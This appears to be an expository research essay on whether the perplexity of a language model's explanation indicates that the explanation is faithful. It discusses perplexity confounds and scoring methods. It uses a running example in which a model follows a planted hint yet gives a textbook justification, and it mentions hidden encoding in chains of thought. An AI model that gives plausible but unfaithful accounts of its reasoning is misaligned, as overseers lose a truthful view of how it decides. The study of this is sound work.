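# Whether the perplexity of an explanation is evidence that it is faithful

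## Faithful explanations and how perplexity is computed

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. By doing this repeatedly, it can answer a question and write an explanation of its answer. The model also assigns a probability to the explanation as a whole. Perplexity is a standard score computed from that probability, and it is lower when the wording is more probable. Some researchers have used low perplexity as a sign that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

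An explanation is any text that gives a reason for a model's output. Explanations of an answer come in two kinds. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer and can use in producing it. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer is already fixed. The same model can do either, depending on the prompt: Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, ran one family of models in both orders, which they call "explain-then-predict" and "predict-then-explain". (A description in words of a model's internal state also counts as an explanation, though it need not concern any particular answer.)

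Suppose a prompt contains an exam question with four options, and above it a note saying that the answer is B. The model answers B because of the note, and would have picked D without it. Two possible explanations of its answer are a textbook argument for B and "the note said B".

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates an existing test with a similar case. A user asks whether 3! equals 3 or 6 and suggests 3, which is wrong. The model writes that 3! = 3 and picks that option without mentioning the suggestion. A reader who knows what a factorial is will notice the error. It is harder to see a problem with the textbook argument for B, because the argument may contain no mistake and B may well be the right answer.

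### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The textbook argument for B is plausible but unfaithful, while "The note said B" is faithful but a rather poor reason for believing B.

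An explanation can easily be convincing without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the case of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then supplies reasons for another model's decisions. Its training rewards text that resembles what people write, whether or not the text matches what the other model computed. They also imagine a system that highlights words in its input to explain each decision. It highlights random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when the decision is wrong. People using this system would do better at their task because the sensible-looking highlights go with correct decisions, but the highlights would still misrepresent what the system relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation,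 may be worse off than a judge who sees no explanation.

Correctness is also distinct from faithfulness. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, quotes a definition in which Oana-Maria Camburu warns against confusing faithfulness with providing a sound argument for solving the task. A sound argument for B exists whether or not any model used it. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, collected 1,183 chains of thought from four models and had experts label each one as faithful or unfaithful. The experts judged 185 of the 790 chains with correct answers unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers faithful. Correctness and faithfulness had a weak positive correlation of 0.286. The labels are open to question, for reasons discussed below, but they at least show that expert readers can separate the two properties in practice.

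Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation describes a computation with a very large number of steps in a few sentences, so it must leave things out. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that every method will eventually fail a strict yes-or-no standard, and they ask for a graded one. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also treats explanations as simplified approximations of a model's internal workings. "The note said B" doesn't describe how the note acted on the model, but it is more faithful than the textbook argument because it names the factor that decided the answer.

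In summarisation research, "faithful" often means that a summary agrees with its source document, regardless of how a model produced the summary.

### Explanatory and causal faithfulness

Siegel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the model's decision-making process. It has causal faithfulness if the model's answer also depends on it. A post-hoc explanation can have at most explanatory faithfulness, because it comes after the answer.

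One of their examples shows how a researcher can check the explanatory kind. Llama 2 70B was given a text saying that three people were riding a carriage pulled by four horses, and had to classify the claim that the horses were scrawny as supported, contradicted or left open. It gave "left open" a probability of 75%. The researchers then changed "four horses" to "four *joyous* horses". The probability of "left open" fell to 4.9%, and that of "contradicted" rose from 23.6% to 94.4%. The model's explanation, written after its answer, was that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny. This is poor reasoning, but the explanation was faithful on this point because it included the word that had changed the prediction.

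To check causal faithfulness, a researcher edits the chain of thought and leaves the question unchanged. Parcalabescu and Frank describe a test in which the researcher changes a line of the reasoning so that 1 × 2 × 3 comes out as 8, then asks for the final answer. A model that still answers 6 has not used that line. They caution that the test assumes the model needed the written reasoning, but on an easy question it may have worked directly from the question.

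In the example of the note, an explanation can have one of the two properties without the other. Suppose the model writes the textbook argument as a chain of thought before it answers. The answer may then depend on the argument, in the sense that a planted mistake halfway through would make the model choose another option. The text would pass a test of dependence but still omit the note, which steered the argument towards B. Siegel and colleagues give two general reasons for measuring the properties separately. More capable models may solve a growing range of tasks without written reasoning, so dependence may be hard to secure. A model might also come to use words differently from humans, through gradual drift or hidden encoding. Its answer would then depend on text that misleads a human reader.

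### Why there is no answer key

We know the cause of the answer in the example of the note because the example stipulates it, but nobody has that information in full for a real model. Shen and colleagues include the model's internal reasoning path as a variable in their definition of the task, but note that the path is unobservable, so there is no direct ground truth against which to check an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures plausibility and cannot supply the ground truth, because people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. For similar reasons, they think nobody can collect labelled examples of faithful explanations to train on.

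The expert annotators for *FaithCoT-Bench* based their labels on visible signs in the text, such as a skipped step or a conclusion that reverses earlier reasoning without comment. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that these signs are practical substitutes for a reasoning path that nobody can inspect. The substitution seems reasonable when a chain of thought has visible flaws in its reasoning, but it should work much less well for a smooth textbook argument that leaves out a note.

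Tests that intervene on the input don't rely on a human judge, but Parcalabescu and Frank argue that they compare a model's outputs with its other outputs, and so measure self-consistency. They regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a model might produce its answers and its explanations through pathways that share no parameters, and the two could still agree on the surface. Siegel and colleagues reply that if changing part of the input shifts the model's output, the experimenter has learned that the reasoning process depends on that part. This seems right. If deleting the note moves the answer from B to D, then the note mattered, whatever the internal pathways are, and the experimenter can fairly ask whether the explanation mentions it. But the test doesn't show how the note had its effect. Looking inside the model may not reveal this reliably either.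 Siegel and colleagues cite a method for finding what a model "knows" from its internal activations, which later work showed often picks up features unrelated to knowledge.

Input tests also take work, since they require a trained helper model, annotated data, or a person to check whether the explanation mentions the planted feature. Perplexity would be an attractive proxy because it needs only the text and a model that can score it.

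### Token probability, log-probability and perplexity

At each position in a text, a language model produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. An operation called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. If $c$ is the text that comes before the explanation, $e_1, \dots, e_T$ are the explanation's $T$ tokens, and $z_{t,k}$ is the logit for token $k$ at position $t$, then the probability of the token that actually appears is

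$$p(e_t \mid c, e_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_{t,e_t})}{\sum_k \exp(z_{t,k})}$$

where $e_{<t}$ stands for the explanation's earlier tokens.

The probability of the whole explanation is the product of its token probabilities. Such products shrink fast. Two hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. For that reason people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, the sequence log-probability:

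$$\log P(e \mid c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(e_t \mid c, e_{<t})$$

This number is never positive, and each further token either lowers it or, if the model was certain of that token, leaves it unchanged. Long texts therefore tend to have very low log-probabilities however natural they are. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the tokens, and then undoes the logarithm:

$$\text{PPL}(e \mid c) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(e_t \mid c, e_{<t})\right)$$

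The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model gives every token in the text probability 1. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity depends on the preceding text $c$ and on the scorer, the model whose logits go into the formula. The scorer may not be the model that gave the answer.

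Correcting for length can reverse a ranking. For example, one explanation might be "The note said B" and another might be "Only B satisfies both conditions in the question", a very short version of the textbook argument. The example treats each word as one token and uses the following invented probabilities from a scorer.

| Explanation | Token probabilities | Joint probability | Log-probability | Perplexity |
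|---|---|---|---|---|
| The note said B | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 1/64 | −4.16 | 2.83 |
| Only B satisfies both conditions in the question | 0.5, eight times | 1/256 | −5.55 | 2.00 |

As a whole, the second text is only a quarter as probable as the first, but it has lower perplexity. A researcher who ranks explanations by joint probability would prefer the faithful one here, while one who ranks them by perplexity would prefer the unfaithful one. "The more probable explanation" could therefore mean either text, depending on which quantity is used.

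### The likelihood assumption

Under the likelihood assumption, an explanation is more likely to be faithful, other things equal, when the model assigns it a higher probability. Lower perplexity should therefore go with greater faithfulness. The assumption has a weak form and a strong form, and evidence for the weak form can easily be mistaken for evidence for the strong one.

The weak form of the claim is that low perplexity is some evidence of faithfulness. This is true if low perplexity is more common among faithful explanations than among unfaithful ones, so that the likelihood ratio, the first frequency divided by the second, is above 1. Suppose 60% of faithful explanations and 50% of unfaithful ones fall below some perplexity threshold. The ratio is then 1.2, and a perplexity below the threshold would raise a 50% prior probability that an explanation is faithful to about 55%.

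The strong form is the much more demanding claim that a perplexity threshold can serve as a test of faithfulness. Such a test would be what Shen and colleagues call a detector, a function that takes a question and a chain of thought and returns 1 for unfaithful or 0 for faithful. With the same invented numbers, anyone who accepted every low-perplexity explanation as faithful would accept half of the unfaithful ones and reject 40% of the faithful ones.

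Researchers have tried using perplexity to detect unfaithful explanations. *FaithCoT-Bench* includes it as a baseline detection method, with sentence fluency as a proxy for faithfulness. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, also describe this baseline as treating fluency as an indicator of faithfulness. Both groups credit the method to a paper by Cui and colleagues on making chains of thought more efficient. Neither group defends the assumption that fluency indicates faithfulness; they include perplexity as a simple method for others to beat. The assumption may be a problem because a fluent sentence can describe reasoning that the model never followed.

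For the prompt with the note, the strong form implies that "the note said B" should have a lower perplexity than the textbook argument, and that the same should hold reliably across similar prompts. The weak form implies only a tendency in that direction over many prompts, so a single reversal would be weak evidence against it. Researchers can check either prediction with hint tests, in which they plant such notes in real prompts and check whether the explanations mention them. The condition "other things equal" is harder to meet. The two explanations share a prompt, a model and an answer, but they differ in length, vocabulary and style, each of which can change perplexity without changing faithfulness.

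## Which probability is measured, and what else moves it

Perplexity depends on the text that comes before the explanation and on the model that scores it, so two papers that both report "the probability of the explanation" may have measured different things.

### Three conditions and three scorers

Let $x$ be the prompt (in the running example, the exam question together with the note), $y$ the model's answer and $e$ the explanation. A researcher can then choose between three probabilities:

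- $p(e)$ is the probability of the explanation with neither the prompt nor the answer in front of it. It measures how ordinary the wording is.
- $p(e \mid x)$ is its probability after the prompt alone. For a chain of thought, this is the probability that the model writes exactly this text before it answers.
- $p(e \mid x, y)$ is its probability after the prompt and the answer, which is where a post-hoc explanation appears.

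A mismatch between the measure and the kind of explanation gives a number for a situation that never occurred. If a researcher computes $p(e \mid x, y)$ for a chain of thought, the answer comes before the reasoning that led to it, and the result measures how well the text would serve as a justification afterwards. Computing $p(e \mid x)$ for a post-hoc explanation has the opposite fault, because it leaves out an answer that the model had in its context. (The probability of the answer given the explanation, $p(y \mid x, e)$, is a separate measure with its own literature.)

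The scorer can be the explained model, the base model it was trained from, or an unrelated model. Only the explained model's probabilities come from the parameters that produced the answer, so they are the natural place to look for information about how it reached that answer. A base model is trained only to predict text, and developers turn it into a chat model by post-training it on instructions, human ratings or other rewards. Its probabilities therefore indicate how expected an explanation was before post-training changed the model's behavior. An unrelated model has no connection to the explained model's computation, so its perplexity could correlate with faithfulness only if faithful and unfaithful explanations differ in their wording.

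All of these measures require log-probabilities for a text that the researcher supplies. Anyone who can run an open-weight model can get them, but many closed models do not return them. A service that reports log-probabilities only for tokens the model has just generated can score a fresh chain of thought, but not an alternative explanation or the same explanation without the question. Shen and colleagues report no perplexity results for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two closed models in their benchmark. Using the base model as the scorer also requires that its developer has released it.

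When researchers can't get perplexities from the model they are studying, they sometimes use another model's. Cui, He and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used Llama 3.1 70B in place of two GPT models. In a preliminary experiment on three kinds of maths problem, they removed randomly chosen steps from the worked examples in a prompt and compared the perplexity of the resulting reasoning with the accuracy of the answers. A small Llama 3 model computed all the perplexities. Lower perplexity went with higher accuracy both for that model's own answers (correlations from −0.69 to −0.997) and for GPT-4o-mini's (from −0.86 to −0.993). The p-values imply that each correlation rests on about ten data points or fewer, and the experiment measured accuracy rather than faithfulness. Still, because the small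 Llama model's perplexity tracked GPT-4o-mini's accuracy so closely, it probably reflects how usable the remaining steps were for both models, and is unlikely to reflect anything specific to the Llama model's own reasoning.

The choice of measure can determine which explanation scores better. The table below continues the example of the note, again treating each word as one token. All the probabilities are invented, and the first row repeats those used earlier.

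| Scorer, and text in front | "The note said B" | Perplexity | "Only B satisfies both conditions in the question" | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained model, prompt | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2.83 | 0.5 (eight times) | 2.00 |
| Explained model, prompt and answer | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | 1.78 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 (six times) | 1.89 |
| Explained model, nothing | 1/4, 1/64, 1/4, 1/16 | 11.31 | 0.25 (five times), 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 3.36 |
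| Base model, prompt | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2.83 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 (three times), 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 3.08 |

When the context contains only the prompt, the textbook argument has the lower perplexity, as before. When the context also includes the answer, the letter B is easier to predict in both texts and the word "note" becomes more likely, so the faithful explanation has the lower perplexity. The faithful explanation also has the lower perplexity under the base model, which assigns less probability to the textbook phrasing. The two explanations and the true cause of the answer are the same in every row.

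### Length and repetition

Perplexity depends on a text's length even though its calculation divides by the number of tokens. The first tokens of a text are hard to predict because the scorer has little context for them, and in a short text they make up much of the average. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 passages from well-written Wikipedia articles. Most of the passages shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and the values became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. Two sentences about the emperor Nero scored 77.3 and 187.9 separately but 60.6 when joined.

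Wang and colleagues put no text before each passage, so their results apply to $p(e)$. Putting a question before the explanation should weaken the effect, because it gives the opening words some context. It probably won't remove the effect, and one-sentence explanations fall in the range of lengths where perplexity was least stable.

Comparing only explanations of similar length could skew the sample, because length may be connected to faithfulness. An admission such as "The note said B" is complete in four words, while an argument from the question takes more words. If faithful explanations of this kind are usually short, matching on length will discard most of them and keep an unusual few. Padding the short ones is no better, because the padding would affect the perplexity being measured.

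Repetition has a larger effect. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each passage once, average perplexity fell from 412 to 36. A few extreme passages must have pulled up the original average, since the standard deviation was 3,546. But perplexity fell in almost all passages and rose in only 2.4%. The passages grew by only about nine tokens on average, so greater length can't explain much of the change. A phrase is easy for a model to predict the second time it appears, and after twelve repetitions average perplexity was below 5.

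Newer scorers have the same problem. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), highly repetitive answers could have low perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B despite being incoherent. A chain of thought is rarely that bad, but it may restate the question or repeat its conclusion several times, and each repetition lowers its perplexity. *RangeSWA* (2026), a paper on a different type of language model, reports perplexity alongside a measure of word variety and a count of repeated four-word sequences. These measures help to catch degenerate text, but they can't separate empty repetition from useful repetition, such as carrying an equation from one line to the next, so a strict penalty on repetition would also penalize careful working.

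### Stock phrases, rare details and punctuation

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied how GPT-2 and GPT-3 models answer multiple-choice questions when the most probable option is taken as the model's answer. They note that generic replies such as "I don't know" often get high probability whatever the question. On one set of easy science questions, picking the most probable option worked better than their own corrected score (73.5% against 63.3% for the largest model). Reading through the questions, they found many stock, textbook-style answers. Familiar wording happened to go with correctness in that dataset, but it need not go with faithfulness, and the textbook argument for B is made almost entirely of familiar wording.

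Specific details have the reverse effect. Holtzman and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if the other option is written "U.S. of A." In another of their examples, a model completes "The bar closed because". The log-probability of "it was 3 AM" is about −16 and that of "it was 3:30AM" is about −20, so the second is roughly 55 times less probable, although it is just as good a reason. A faithful explanation may need such details. If a patient's potassium level of 6.3 decided a model's diagnosis, an explanation that gives the figure will often be less probable than one that mentions "abnormal blood results". The penalty is smaller when the detail appears in the prompt, because the model can copy it, and larger when the model computed it.

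One possible remedy is to estimate whether each token was an acceptable continuation and ignore how probable it was among the acceptable ones. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) describes a calibration of this kind, which converts a raw token probability into an estimate of whether the token belongs to the set of reasonable continuations. In one example, "airplane" gets 0.58 in a context where it fits and 0.001 in one where it doesn't. Applied to explanations, such a method would stop penalising "3:30" for having many alternatives. But it measures acceptability, which is close to plausibility, so the textbook argument would pass easily.

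Removing only the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity in Wang and colleagues' data from 169 to 280, with the largest changes in short texts. A researcher can give all explanations the same punctuation before scoring them. The scored text then differs from what the model wrote, but the difference is minor if only a full stop was missing.

### Prompt format and sampling temperature

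The wording of the prompt can affect an explanation's probability as much as the wording of the explanation itself. Holtzman and colleagues tried fifteen prompt templates on a task of labeling a sentence's sentiment. With the largest GPT-3 model and raw probabilities, accuracy averaged 72.5%, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points across templates. These figures concern the ranking of short labels, but there is no obvious reason for longer texts to be less sensitive to the prompt. For example, "Explain why B is correct" is likely to favor the textbook argument more than "What made you choose B?", which leaves more room to mention the note.

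The most defensible way to measure the perplexity of an explanation the model has already written is to condition on the exact prompt the model received. However, this makes perplexities hard to compare when the prompts are worded differently. Averaging over several templates makes the comparison more stable, but it includes prompts the model wasn't given when it answered.

Temperature is a setting that makes a model's choice of tokens more or less random. It divides the logits before the softmax:

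$$p_\tau(k) = \frac{\exp(z_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

A temperature of $\tau = 1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, then $\tau = 0.5$ changes these to about 0.94 and 0.06. Scoring at a low temperature therefore lowers perplexity for texts that follow the model's most probable tokens and raises it for texts that depart from them.

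Temperature also matters when the model writes the explanation. At a low temperature it mostly picks the most probable tokens, so the text will tend to have low perplexity when scored at $\tau = 1$. If a dataset mixes explanations generated at different temperatures, a difference in perplexity could come entirely from the temperatures. Researchers can prevent this by generating every explanation at one temperature and scoring them all at $\tau = 1$. But if the generation temperature is very low, all the explanations will tend to have low perplexity, and with so little variation even a real relation between perplexity and faithfulness would be hard to detect.

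### Many phrasings of one reason

The number of ways to phrase a reason is another confound, because a language model divides its probability among strings, while faithfulness depends on what the strings mean. "The note said B", "I went with the hint above" and "B, because the prompt gave it as the answer" all give the same reason, but each has its own probability. The more ways there are to phrase a reason, the less probability is left for any one of them.

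Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. Their main example asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but much of the model's probability goes to "bathtub", which means nearly the same and isn't on the list. The wrong option "puddle" can then win. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a formula for the amount of competition. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the list of options and $\mathcal{G}_\ell$ is the set of all strings that mean the same as option $\ell$, including $\ell$ itself, then

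$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \big( P(\mathcal{G}_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \big)$$

The same paper points out that competition can't change the winner if the probability on all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Short answers sometimes meet this condition, but explanations almost never will. In the first row of the table above, the joint probabilities of the two explanations differ by about 0.012, and about 0.98 of the probability lies on other strings.

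To test how much damage the competition does in practice, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the question. Instead of scoring "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because", they scored "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so". The scored string is then the same for every option, so the options no longer compete. The 3 AM and 3:30 versions, whose scores had differed by 4, now both scored about −12. They conclude that competition was the main reason uncorrected scores did poorly. Their accuracy figures support this less clearly. Across eight models, raw probability did better on the reversed questions for four, worse for three (including the largest) and equally well for one. Competition clearly affects the scores of individual strings, but how much it contributes to the overall errors is uncertain.

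The direct remedy is to add up the probabilities of all explanations that give the same reason. If $B$ is a function that assigns each explanation to a reason $r$, then

$$P(r \mid x) = \sum_{e \,:\, B(e) = r} p(e \mid x)$$

No one can list every paraphrase, so researchers estimate the sum by sampling. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) did this for answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled many responses to each question at temperature 1, used a strong language model to reduce each response to a short answer, and counted how often each answer occurred. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as the same answer. The method needs only generated text, so it also works for closed models whose log-probabilities are unavailable.

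Counting every phrasing of a reason can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that out of 100 sampled explanations for B, 15 cite the note, 70 argue from the question and 15 do something else (these numbers are again invented). The single string "The note said B" is four times as probable as "Only B satisfies both conditions in the question", but arguing from the question is nearly five times as probable as citing the note once all phrasings are counted. Sampling gives imprecise estimates for rare reasons. A reason with a probability of 1% will appear about once in 100 samples, and often not at all.

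Researchers also have to decide which explanations mean the same thing. Reducing "It's Paris" to "Paris" is easy, but it is harder to say whether "The note said B" and "The note said B, and I checked that it was right" give one reason or two. They make different claims about how the model reached its answer, and a coarse grouping would erase that difference, which is the one that matters for faithfulness. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) uses a grouping fixed in advance, which at least prevents researchers from adjusting it to suit the result. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) also tracks the probability that falls outside the declared meanings. This would be 15% in the invented sample above, and a large value would suggest that the list of reasons is incomplete.

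Summing over meanings also favors vague explanations. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* notes that "P or Q" can receive a higher raw probability than "P and Q" because there are more ways to satisfy it. For the same reason, "something in the prompt influenced me" must be at least as probable as "the note influenced me" if the note is part of the prompt. The paper corrects for this by checking whether a model satisfies a statement more often than chance would predict. It is unclear what the chance level would be for free-text reasons.

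### What calibration would and would not fix

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often its answers are correct. When its most common answer to each of a set of questions appears 70% of the time, that answer should be correct for 70% of the questions. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on four datasets, using models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models were reliably calibrated on the meaning of their answers when they replied with a word or a sentence. Post-trained models and base models that wrote a chain of thought first were not reliably calibrated.

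Their explanation is that if a base model were 70% confident but only 60% accurate on some class of questions, it could lower its training loss by shifting probability away from every phrasing of its most likely answer. Pretraining should make this correction if the model can predict, before writing the first word, which answer it is likely to give. With a chain of thought it often can't, because the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't yet written.

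This does not justify using the base model as scorer, because the frequency in question is how often answers are correct, and there is no corresponding set of correct explanations. A base model learned from text that people wrote, so if its probabilities for reasons were calibrated, they would match how often the writers of similar texts give each reason. People who explain exam answers mostly argue from the question, so a calibrated base model would give such an argument a high probability even when the answer came from a note.

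Methods that correct poor calibration after training need a sample with reference values. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* and *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* both fit their corrections on such samples, and the latter finds that GPT-4.1-mini's corrected probabilities are still imperfect on new cases. To calibrate an explanation's probability against faithfulness, researchers would need a sample of explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Planted notes could supply one for a narrow class of cases, but the resulting correction might not carry over to other causes.

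### Subtracting the probability of the wording

Stock phrases and rare words affect $p(e)$ and $p(e \mid x)$ alike, so subtracting one from the other should cancel much of their effect. The difference is the pointwise mutual information of the explanation and the prompt:

$$\text{PMI}(e, x) = \log p(e \mid x) - \log p(e) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p(e_t \mid x, e_{<t})}{p(e_t \mid e_{<t})}$$

Using the table's invented numbers for the explained model, the score is 5.55 for "The note said B" and 4.16 for the textbook argument. The faithful explanation now ranks first, although its perplexity after the prompt was higher. Its words are unusual in general, and the prompt makes them much more likely.

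Holtzman and colleagues used this idea to correct for surface form competition, but found that estimates of $p(e)$ "vary wildly". A fragment such as "it was 3 AM" rarely appears in training text with nothing before it, so language models give unstable estimates of its probability. The researchers therefore used the probability of $e$ after a short neutral phrase, such as "because", as the baseline. The resulting score was best or tied for best on 62.5% of the datasets for the largest GPT-3 model. It raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on a task about choosing sensible endings, apparently because the wrong endings were strange in themselves and the subtraction removed that clue. The subtraction could also hide the strangeness of an explanation that contradicts itself. The correction reduced prompt sensitivity only slightly,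 with the standard deviation across the fifteen sentiment templates falling from 15.7 to 14.0 points.

Pointwise mutual information has a more basic limit as evidence of faithfulness, because it measures how strongly the explanation's wording depends on the prompt, not what the answer depended on. Putting a note in the prompt makes any mention of a note more probable, even when the model ignored it. The measure is also symmetric, so it is high whenever the explanation would help someone guess the prompt, and an explanation could score well merely by restating the question.

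Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, proposed a related score called Information Gain, which Shen and colleagues later included in their benchmark. For a chain of thought $C$ with tokens $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and a question $Q$, it is

$$\text{IG}(C,Q) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(c_i \mid c_{<i}) \log p(c_i \mid c_{<i}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(c_i \mid c_{<i}, Q) \log p(c_i \mid c_{<i}, Q)$$

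Li and colleagues present Information Gain as the entropy of the chain minus its entropy given the question. But their formula includes a term only for the token that came next, whereas an entropy would include one for every token that could have. It also differs from pointwise mutual information, because it multiplies each log-probability by the probability itself. If the question raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.3, the token adds 3.40 to the pointwise mutual information but *lowers* the Information Gain by 0.32. If the question raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, pointwise mutual information rises by 0.59 and Information Gain by 0.25. This happens because $-p \log p$ is small for very rare tokens and largest at a probability of about 0.37. Information Gain can therefore fall when the question makes a rare but relevant word much more likely, which is when one would most want it to rise.

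In one analysis, Li and colleagues take a high score to mean that the chain adds little to the question. Maths problems had the lowest scores, and writing a chain of thought helped most on them. In another analysis, they associate a high score with faithfulness, because unfaithful chains scored lower than faithful ones on two logic datasets. The two readings are compatible, but together they imply that a chain containing a lot of new and necessary calculation will look less faithful than one that mostly rearranges the question.

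The comparison on the logic datasets also depends on how Li and colleagues define the groups. They call a chain unfaithful if only one of the chain and the answer is right, and their faithful group contains only cases where both are right. In a sample of 50 chains from each dataset, written by Llama 3.1 8B, every mismatch was a wrong chain with a right answer. Wrong chains may therefore score lower in general, because they would tend to omit facts from the question whether or not the model relied on the chain. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) adds that relevant information has to pass from the prompt through the chain to the answer, and Information Gain covers only the link from the prompt to the chain.

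### Comparing two scorers

The last remedy keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model. If $M$ is the explained model and $R$ is a reference model, the contrast is

$$D(e) = \log p_M(e \mid x) - \log p_R(e \mid x)$$

The effect of wording to which any model would assign high or low probability should mostly cancel, leaving what is specific to $M$. This is appealing because faithfulness concerns how one particular model reached its answer, and a signal shared by every scorer can hardly reflect that.

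However, the contrast left after the subtraction reflects much besides reasoning. If the reference is the base model, the contrast isolates the effects of post-training, including a change of style. In the table above, the base model and the explained model give "The note said B" the same probability, so its contrast is zero. The textbook argument is unfaithful, but it gets 3.47 because post-training has made exam-style prose more probable. The subtraction can also remove real evidence. If the base model would have followed the note too, and would have said so for that reason, the two models agree and the contrast is zero.

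With an unrelated reference model, the contrast also reflects differences in knowledge. A model that is better at chemistry will assign a correct chemical argument a higher probability than a weaker model does, whether or not it used that argument. The two models may also split text into tokens differently, so researchers have to compare total log-probabilities or divide them by the number of characters.

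The average of the contrast $D(e)$ over explanations that $M$ itself writes equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which is never negative. A model's own explanations will therefore have a positive contrast on average even if every one of them is unfaithful. To learn anything about faithfulness, a researcher would have to compare explanations that the same model wrote for similar prompts and check whether the faithful ones have a larger contrast.

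## The arguments that a probable explanation is a faithful one

Low perplexity is evidence of faithfulness only if it is more common among faithful explanations than among unfaithful ones (a likelihood ratio above 1). Most low-perplexity explanations may be faithful just because most explanations are, even if perplexity is unrelated to faithfulness. For example, experts who labeled 1,183 chains of thought for Shen and colleagues judged 794 of them, about two thirds, to be faithful.

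Imagine 300 explanations with the same proportion, 200 faithful and 100 unfaithful, and suppose as before that 60% of the faithful ones and 50% of the unfaithful ones have low perplexity. That makes 120 faithful and 50 unfaithful explanations with low perplexity, so anyone who learns that an explanation has low perplexity should raise their confidence that it is faithful from 67% to about 71%. With the two rates swapped, 100 faithful and 60 unfaithful explanations have low perplexity, and confidence should fall to about 63%. The same calculation in odds is

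$$\frac{P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{low})}{P(\text{unfaithful} \mid \text{low})} = \frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})} \times \frac{P(\text{low} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{low} \mid \text{unfaithful})}$$

The prior odds are 2, so the original rates give odds of 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 and the swapped rates give 2 × 0.83 = 1.67.

Most low-perplexity explanations are faithful under either set of rates. With the swapped rates, a researcher who looked only at low-perplexity explanations would find 63% of them faithful and might take this as evidence that low perplexity indicates faithfulness, even though 71% of high-perplexity explanations would be faithful.

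Work on chains of thought, self-explanation and uncertainty suggests four arguments that the ratio might be above 1.

### Sampling

The simplest argument starts from the fact that a model's probabilities determine what it writes.

1. The probability $p(e \mid x)$ is how often the model writes the chain of thought $e$ in response to the prompt $x$.
2. The model has the chain in its context when it produces the answer, so the chain is part of the process that leads to the answer.
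3. Therefore, the more often the model writes a chain, the more likely that chain is to describe how it reached its answer.

Premise 1 is true by definition if the model samples at a temperature of 1. Premise 2 is true in that the model can use the chain, but how much it does varies. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) estimated a causal structure for each combination of model and task by intervening on one variable and observing the effect on another. Putting worked examples in the prompt strengthened the causal structure, while supervised fine-tuning and training on human feedback weakened it. Supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning makes similar reasoning more probable, so a chain's probability might rise while its influence on the answer falls.

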